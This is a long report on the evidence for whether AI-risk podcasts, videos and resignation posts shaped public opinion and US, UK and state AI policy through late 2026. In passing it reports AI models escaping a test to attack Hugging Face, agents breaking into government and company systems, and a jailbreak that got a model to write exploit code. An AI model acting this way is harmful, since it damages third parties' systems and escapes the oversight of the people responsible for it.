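*Doom Debates* was not in the original ranking, but Shapira's figures allow a rough estimate. The show gets 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing a month and costs $150,000 a year to produce, which works out to about 96 unweighted minutes of viewing per dollar. That figure would be considerably lower if it counted Shapira's unpaid work as a cost, as Abramovitch's method requires.

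At February's rate of 2,000 viewing hours per video, *Doom Debates* would get about 6.2 million minutes of viewing a year from one video a week. At August's rate, it would get about 14.4 million. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 110 million views within days. If each view lasted ten seconds, which is only an assumption, people spent about 18 million minutes on the post, equal to between one and three years of viewing for the show.

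Neither total measures persuasion. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past it or mistake it for an Anthropic advertisement. A *Doom Debates* viewer may hear the whole argument but may already have believed it for years. The total also counts every minute equally, though the hundredth probably matters much less to a viewer than the first.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, by the creator who corrected the ranking, therefore suggests counting actions instead. In May 2025 a little-known YouTube channel, Siliconversations, published a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. ControlAI's film with another channel, Rational Animations, had about 18 times as many views, but the creator believes it led to far fewer emails.

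Emails are a better measure of what campaigners want than audience minutes, but they still don't measure influence. lgonza estimates that ControlAI's far larger email campaign, which also targeted American politicians, directly produced at most ten British signatures. At that rate, 2,000 emails would be unlikely to win over even one MP.

Extinction also makes up a small part of what people see about AI. *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with over 2 billion total views. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered hostile ones by about three to one, and many were jokes or tips for finding a job. Extinction accounted for 8 per cent of the views of hostile videos, compared with 22 per cent for creative theft and 19 per cent for deepfakes and misinformation. Language models classified the videos, and the keyword search may have missed some.

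### What experiments on creators and news outlets found

The best evidence on whether online hosts can change political opinions comes from *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US election. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five left-leaning creators from August to December. Some participants got creators who mostly discussed politics, and others got creators who mostly covered subjects like food or fashion and occasionally a policy issue. A placebo group got creators who avoided politics. To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some of them $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed.

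Around election time, the quiz-takers who followed left-leaning creators were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the placebo group. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The true effect on opinion may be smaller, because the placebo group had moved to the right. But in January the same quiz-takers were still about ten percentage points more likely to donate to liberal causes than either the placebo group or people who had received no recommendations. They were no more likely to vote or attend a protest.

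The mostly apolitical creators moved policy views about as much as the political ones, although they made far fewer political videos. Participants also rated them as more trustworthy. If the same is true of AI, a cooking channel that occasionally mentions superintelligence may persuade more people per minute of AI coverage than a show devoted to the subject.

Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, since people who choose to follow a creator should feel closer to that creator than people who are paid to. That is plausible, but people who choose a creator also tend to agree with them already, so their opinions have less room to change. Views on party politics are also hard to change. Opinions about an unfamiliar idea like an AI pause might shift more easily, though they might also revert as easily.

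News coverage has a clearer effect on what people talk about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, worked with 33 mostly small American news outlets. Two to five outlets at a time prepared articles on one subject, such as immigration or climate. The researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would appear in. They ran this experiment 35 times and counted Twitter posts about the wider policy area.

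Over a week, the articles produced about 13,000 extra posts, or 62.7 per cent of a normal day's discussion and about a tenth of a normal week's. The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. The opinions in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' point of view, although this may be because different people were posting, not because anyone changed their mind. A few small outlets can start a national discussion by covering the same subject at once, but they have to keep covering it to sustain the discussion.

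Getting people to discuss a subject, or even teaching them about it, doesn't necessarily change what they want done. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments conducted with Focus Online, a very large German news site, on about 15,000 people. The articles strongly affected what participants knew about subjects like crime and the economy, but had almost no effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term.

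An obscure show's main difficulty may be getting anyone to listen. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that people avoid unfamiliar news sources, but that once they see the coverage, it influences them about as much as coverage from established outlets. Shapira's habit of appearing on other people's programmes therefore makes sense.

### Evidence about AI risk itself

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on podcasts about AI risk. The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied comes closest, because most of it was a 35-minute conversation between a host and a guest. The average estimate of the danger rose by about six points. The median rose by 20 points, but this overstates the change because the survey offered broad ranges, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range before and after.

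People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This suggests that long conversations persuade newcomers most, and newcomers are scarce in an advocacy show's audience. However, there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an author for an hour may feel they ought to agree.

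Ten earlier surveys of 50 people each also found that articles and videos about AI risk raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction, from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. They did not test how long the change lasted. A better experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, took place in June 2026. According to its registration, it randomly assigned participants to different videos and measured their support for regulating AI, among other things. But it was mostly about jobs and income, and no results seem to be public yet.

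The national polls make it unlikely that the shows had a large effect on public concern. On YouGov's question, concern about extinction in spring 2026 was no higher than in April 2023, before *Doom Debates* existed. It had risen since late 2024, but most of that rise had happened by June 2025, a month before *AI in Context* released its AI 2027 film. Concern might still have been lower without the shows.

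### How general-audience hosts took up the subject

Hosts with much larger audiences were discussing AI risk well before September 2026. Steve Bannon's *War Room* had a correspondent, Joe Allen, who had warned for years about attempts to merge people with machines. Bannon therefore had his own reasons to distrust the AI companies, apart from anything AI safety campaigners told him. Ezra Klein of The New York Times interviewed a former White House AI adviser in March 2025 and Eliezer Yudkowsky that October, soon after Yudkowsky's book came out. Steven Bartlett interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in June 2025 and Stuart Russell that December on *The Diary of a CEO*, a British show with a large YouTube following.

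These guests had each won a Nobel prize or written a bestseller or a standard textbook. Their scientific standing and book publicity probably got them invited, and none needed an advocacy show to introduce them. One of the interviews, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, also led many people to sign up for PauseAI, according to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*.

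Campaigners paid for some of the other coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI said its own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Sponsored creators did not always fully agree with the campaigners. Hank Green, whose SciShow ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he took the warnings seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

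Glenn Beck and Bannon joined Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in endorsing a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Their support made it easier for conservatives to criticise AI companies, but the declaration did not call for a pause.

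Joe Rogan, who had interviewed Yampolskiy in July 2025, gave an unusually clear reason for his alarm. In an episode released on 29 September 2026, he told the comedian Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble." According to indy100's *Joe Rogan shares his fears over the future of AI*, he said AIs were already breaking into websites and asked what would happen when they took over the power grid. That week OpenAI had apologised for one of its agents breaking into an Australian government website. Rogan talked about such incidents, though his earlier guests may have prepared him to see the danger in them.

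The experiments and polls don't show campaigners having as much influence as David Sacks claims when he blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. His theory is also convenient for an ally of the industry, because companies that blame propaganda for the hostility need not ask what people dislike about their products.

### Dwarkesh Patel changes his mind

Few hosts have closer contact with AI researchers than Dwarkesh Patel, whose guests have included Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Abramovitch and Chen disagreed about whether to rank him. Chen thought he reached important people, while Abramovitch thought too few of his episodes were about AI safety.

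At the start of 2026, Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he changed his mind over about three months. He attributes the change mostly to AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, above all mathematics, and to what this implied for AI research. He also cites an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic.

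Patel had long known the argument for doom. He interviewed Yudkowsky for about four hours in April 2023, and the interview did not convince him that superintelligence was close. He recalled in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that for a year and a half before his essay, he had been one of the main people arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job held it back. So the new results probably changed his forecast more than better advocacy did.

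Patel says he had been debating the question with people on and off the podcast, so conversation still played some part. According to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen in October about an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and refused to explain why. Listeners could not have checked that remark. Patel was also worried by then, and thought it "very plausible" that AIs that deceived people and attacked institutions would eventually take over.

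Patel's new view gave other people a reason to discuss a pause, though expecting superintelligence soon is not the same as wanting one. Hot Air, a conservative site, passed his concerns on to readers who may never listen to a technology podcast. He then appeared on *The Long Game*, hosted by two of Joe Biden's former national security officials. The show's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* says he and the hosts discussed what it would take for the United States and China to agree on limits.

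Patel's own programme also hosted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board in September. Christiano put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if development continued as fast as possible. He wanted to pause progress on the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and safety work was ready, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

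### Why one resignation post spread and others did not

Other researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before Coxon, so earlier posts offer a rough test of what was different in September. Lichtenberg compared the view counts of three resignation posts. A February essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, is a useful fourth case, although he had not resigned. *Something Big Is Happening For Sure* (Twyman, 2026) reprinted the essay with its view count.

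| Author | Date | Message | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had come second to new products | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | The world was "in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer | February 2026 | AI was about to transform ordinary people's lives | 82 million |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives | Over 100 million within days |

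Seniority does not explain the differences, since Leike had held a much more senior post than Coxon. Nor did Coxon have a new argument.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to anger about data centres, which was barely a political issue when Leike resigned but had spread to a majority of the public in early 2026. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to believe the worst of it. But few opponents of data centres mention losing control of AI. Shumer also reached 82 million views in February, when that anger was only starting to spread, so there was a large audience for alarm about AI in the same month that Sharma's post went largely unnoticed. Shumer wrote plainly for family and friends and compared the moment to the weeks before Covid, while Sharma's phrase could have referred to almost anything.

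Shumer's success also shows that reach alone did not cause the events of September, since his essay did not lead the heads of rival AI companies to call for a slowdown. Coxon's post had confirmation from people still inside the company, which Shumer's essay lacked. Axios reported that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Evan Hubinger backed it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave reporters and investors another reason to care what its staff believed.

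Between February and September the models had also become more capable, and some had broken into real companies' systems. Amodei gave these two developments, neither of which came from a podcast, as his reasons for wanting a slowdown. Faster progress better explains the alarm among researchers, who could see it in their own work, while the break-ins gave everyone else a concrete example of the danger. In July and August, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to four groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who rated them as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story that worked with all four groups began with present harms, moved on to the OpenAI models' escape and attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe.

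Luck probably affected the size of Coxon's audience too. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose between 48 unknown songs. Some of them could see what others in their group had downloaded, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but most could have done either. Videos about AI can be just as unpredictable. Drew Spartz told fellow creators that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it got 10 million views.

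Four posts are too few to separate all these causes, because several things changed at once and X may have changed how it promotes posts. Most likely, the break-ins and faster progress had already alarmed people inside the companies, Coxon's post happened to spread, and his colleagues' support turned it into a political story. The shows explain less of the timing. By February 2026 *AI in Context* had millions of views and *Doom Debates* was well over a year old, yet Sharma's warning soon faded.

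### Influence on a few people

A show with a small audience can still matter if the right people watch. Suppose a senator's adviser on AI has an audience weight of 1,000 on Abramovitch's scale. Two such advisers watching for an hour each would count for as much as the 2,000 hours that average people spend on an episode of *Doom Debates*. The weight is invented, and nobody knows how many advisers watch, but the example shows why total viewing could badly underestimate a show's influence.

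Recruiting activists is easier to observe. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira promoted a march for an AI treaty on 14 November and asked for donations. Some people say Miles's videos helped bring them into AI safety, which is a slower form of recruitment. Some of them may have gone on to work for AI companies or advise governments, where they could have helped write statements like the one employees signed in July. No one seems to have asked the signatories what first interested them in the subject.

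Shows can also give people practice in making the case. A campaigner who has heard Shapira answer the same objection 20 times should be better prepared when a legislator raises it. This preparation would help organisations like ControlAI even if no episode changed a listener's mind, but its effect would be very hard to measure.

Evidence that advocacy shows have influenced other hosts is mixed. The clearest case is Labenz, who said publicly that *Doom Debates* had made him more candid about his fears. Shapira also says he raised the P(doom) of the host of *Milk Road AI*, an investing show that describes itself as 99 per cent optimistic about AI, in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, recorded in July 2026. This is his own account, and an estimate that rises during a friendly interview may not last any longer than Destiny's did. Labenz's co-host, Prakash Narayanan, debated Shapira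 in June and later came on *Doom Debates*. He expected AI to start improving itself within a year but still put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

No politician appears to have said publicly that a podcast changed their mind about a pause. Sanders made a widely watched video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group. Sanders was already one of the industry's best-known critics in Congress, so the video may have widened Ladish's audience, thanks to Sanders's fame, more than it changed Sanders's opinions.

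## Whether public attention has changed AI policy

A politician who changes their mind about AI still has to get legislation passed, and many popular proposals never become law. Political scientists use "policy responsiveness" to mean how closely government decisions follow public opinion. Their research on other issues gives some idea of what the surge of attention in September 2026 might achieve.

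### What happened on other issues

In the best-known study, published in 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared the influence of average citizens, people near the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. Once they accounted for the other two groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect. They also found that the American system resists change of any kind. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

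Many newspapers took this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy, and critics reexamined the data. Average and affluent Americans usually want the same thing, so it is hard to tell statistically whose wishes influenced policy. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent, which is weak evidence of oligarchy. But this criticism doesn't challenge the finding that policy is resistant to change, which matters more for a pause on AI because companies can carry on unless a new law stops them.

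Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) studied 39 policies across the American states, on subjects from abortion to gambling. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on salient issues. This gives campaigners some reason to seek more attention, but the finding is a correlation, and newspapers also write more about a policy when legislators are already acting on it.

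John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. Kingdon argues that three processes happen more or less separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals that may sit unused for years, and an election or a change in the national mood alters what is politically possible. A law becomes likely when somebody brings the three together during a short opportunity, which Kingdon calls a policy window. This window is a period of time, unlike the Overton window, which is a range of positions.

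Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why such opportunities are short. A dramatic event alarms the public, who assume that the problem can be solved. Then they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and their attention moves to a newer issue. Downs added that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm usually outlive it. The US government, for instance, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, when alarm about pollution was near its first peak.

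Gun control is the main counterexample to the hope that public attention and a popular proposal will produce a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, 54 senators voted for wider background checks, six short of the 60 needed. Congress passed a narrower law in 2022, after a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, but it did not require checks on all sales. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting led to about 15 per cent more gun bills over the next year in the state where it happened. But the clearest effect on enacted laws was in Republican-controlled legislatures, which passed more laws loosening gun restrictions.

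Judging by this record, alarm about AI will probably lead to many bills but few laws. It is likely to work best where campaigners only have to stop something, as Leicht also predicted.

### The vote to protect state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senate rules keep most measures unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, rewrote the clause. The new text would have required states to comply with the ten-year moratorium to receive money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

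People who agreed on little else objected to the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it. Musicians in Nashville feared for a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee took up their cause. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. On *War Room*, Steve Bannon attacked the moratorium and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis urged listeners to call their senators. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

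The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. The clause was doomed once Blackburn withdrew, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, had also objected because they wanted to keep their own powers, whatever Bannon's listeners thought. The callers were an organised minority, since few Americans had heard of the clause. Bannon's opposition to the clause probably mattered most because it let Republican senators oppose a measure their party's leaders wanted without looking like allies of the left.

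In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws. In the order he also threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept those laws, NPR reported, reviving much the same threat that the Senate had voted to remove.

### Data centres

Local campaigns have stopped construction of some data centres, which no one in Congress has done. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data-centre projects between late March and June 2025. Most of that sum was for delayed projects, some of which may still go ahead.

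Public pressure was plainly the main cause in several of these cases. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's drinking-water wells. The next month, Google withdrew its plan for a large site in Indianapolis at a council meeting, just before the council was to decide on it, and residents in the room cheered.

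But a developer who loses in one place can often build nearby. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a huge data centre project in August 2025, largely because of its demand for water and power. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that would use much less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity supply that December. The campaigners had changed how the data centre would be cooled, which was one of their concerns, but they had not reduced the computing power available to train AI.

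State laws on data centres have mostly dealt with electricity supply. A Texas law of 2025 requires new data centres above a certain size to cut their power use when the grid is close to failing, and an Oregon law of the same year puts them in their own class of customer so that households do not pay to connect them. Maine's legislature went much further in April 2026 and voted to halt large new data centres until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

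### The bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed a halt or a power to halt at almost every stage of AI development. The table covers the main proposals, with details mostly from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would or could halt | Status in early December 2026 |
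|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium (Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez) | Construction of new AI data centres, until Congress passes national safeguards | Proposed in spring; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced development, until federal safety rules are in place | Announced on 3 September; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Systems already in use, if the Homeland Security Department orders a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Introduced in July; in committee |
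| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, at first with Obernolte) | A company's AI development, if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte formally joining |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Release of an advanced model without government approval | Introduced; no Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Release of dangerous models, and growth in capabilities above a set rate | Discussion draft; one Republican backer |

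None of the six bills revives the 2023 request for a fixed-term halt to training. Sanders' two bills would stop work until Congress acts, or permanently in the case of superintelligence. The other four would let work continue unless an official intervened.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the verified slowdown Amodei wants. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tell companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

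Sanders and Greg Casar would ban systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first part of that definition is hard to apply because AI already outperforms people at some kinds of thinking and not at others. Somebody would have to decide how many kinds a system must match or exceed before it is banned.

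The Kill Switch Act has a different drafting problem. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. However, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Leicht expects this sort of imprecision when a subject is in the news.

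None of these proposals had passed by the end of November. The House Science Committee approved 11 smaller AI bills in July, mostly on subjects such as research and education, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte called this "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate also left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

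### What attention did to the bills

Many of these ideas are older than the September uproar. Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft that the FRONTIER Act came from on 4 June, and Sanders and Casar announced their ban five days before Jacob Coxon resigned. Adam Schiff was responding to the news when he wrote on 13 September that it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". But in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also says he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, and he had already sponsored several AI bills. The warnings may still have made him want to act faster or demand more.

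The contents of the bills changed more clearly. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this provision. The FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced in July, still barred states from adding new duties for developers in several areas. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would also leave stricter state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

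On 16 September a coalition of advocates wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, signed the new letter, which did not ask for a pause. The signatories called their requests a minimum, so they had not necessarily given up on a pause.

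September's attention probably helped change the text, but a shift in bargaining power at about the same time could also have changed it. Trahan was already facing opposition to the original provision in June, and by November Democrats had won the midterms and had less reason to trade away state laws for Republican votes.

### The British debates

British campaigners have also secured parliamentary debates without changing the law. The two House of Lords debates that ControlAI helped bring about let peers question ministers but were not binding. The government rejected both a proposed emergency shutdown power and Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence.

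The cause is easier to trace here than in Washington, because a small organisation that approached legislators directly helped draft both proposals. The wider alarm after Coxon's resignation can at most have helped Sobel attract supporters.

### State laws on frontier AI

The frontier AI laws that states have enacted are mostly about disclosure. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide from November 2026, lists four:

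- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.
- Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

As Tam describes them, none of these laws limits how powerful a model a company may train. Tam also found that the federal proposals for mandatory requirements had not yet become law.

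Two California bills allow a rough comparison between a loud campaign and a quieter one. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and build in a way to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue those that failed to. The bill was debated nationally, with Musk and many Hollywood actors supporting it and much of the technology industry opposing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill that had caused much less public controversy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that state bills after SB 1047 shifted towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over that bill.

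This fits Leicht's view that precise rules do better away from public attention. But SB 53 required much less of the companies, which alone could explain why Newsom signed it. The fight over the first bill may also have helped SB 53 by convincing legislators and companies that some law was coming.

California became more ambitious after the autumn's alarm. In November 2026 it proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These were only proposals, but given their timing, they are more likely than the laws already in force to be a result of public attention.

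### The export controls on Claude Fable

The federal government's most forceful action against an American AI model had little to do with public opinion. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the government sent the company a letter forbidding all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, whether inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

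The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work, and later found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

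A senior official gave a second reason, telling Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously. The release was supposed to be the first test of an executive order on AI safeguards that Trump had signed a week earlier. The official said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said officials had asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without explaining the problem.

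The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company also promised to expand the government's early access to powerful new models and provide staff to help test them. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter, seen by Bloomberg, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

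OpenAI was affected too. At the government's request, it first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that officials had approved. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Public attention was at most a distant cause of Fable's withdrawal. No mass campaign had asked the government for it, and the stated trigger was a private report from a large company. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in AI policy debate, most visible among senior Trump administration officials, to the April announcement of Anthropic's first Mythos model. That model's hacking abilities had alarmed officials long before Coxon's post alarmed the public.

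Shapira was right that the order proved the government could stop a leading company from offering a model. But the order stopped people from using two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. It also rested on a disputed use of export law, so a longer halt might not survive in court. An unexpected order over a possible security flaw is a weak precedent for a pause that would need to last until researchers understood how to control a superintelligence.

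### The White House accord

The September uproar had more influence on Trump's agreement with the AI companies. On 15 September, a day after Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, Mike Johnson announced that the president planned to meet AI leaders, according to 720 The Voice's *AI Debate Rages In Both Parties* (2026). On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

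Companies that sign are supposed to set up four layers of protection: controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this requirement to incidents that several signatories had disclosed.

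The accord does not call for a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, and it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump described it as morally binding.

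The timing suggests that public alarm helped bring about the meeting, but it does not seem to have determined the accord's terms, which reflect what the president and the companies were already willing to accept. Amodei and Altman had already promised outside evaluators more access than the accord requires, and Trump had said for weeks that he did not want to hold the industry back.

Public attention may still have created an office that will outlast it, a pattern Downs described. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early December, it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The deadline is firmer than the accord's original wording, but the accord sets no penalty for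 companies that miss it.

Companies have also delayed some work on their own. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI had paused for a shorter time earlier in the autumn. Both pauses actually halted some frontier training, but no government had ordered them and each company could resume whenever it liked.

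### China and computer chips

Coxon resigned shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to CBS News. After they met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

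Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said it will limit the training of frontier models. In November 2024, before the surge in public attention, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials in both countries had military reasons to discuss AI, so public alarm may have made the subject a higher priority, but it was probably not why they discussed it.

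The United States does restrict some frontier development abroad, by controlling which chips Chinese companies can buy. Trump loosened those controls in December 2025, when his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Congress began pushing hard for tighter controls in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers in both parties wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

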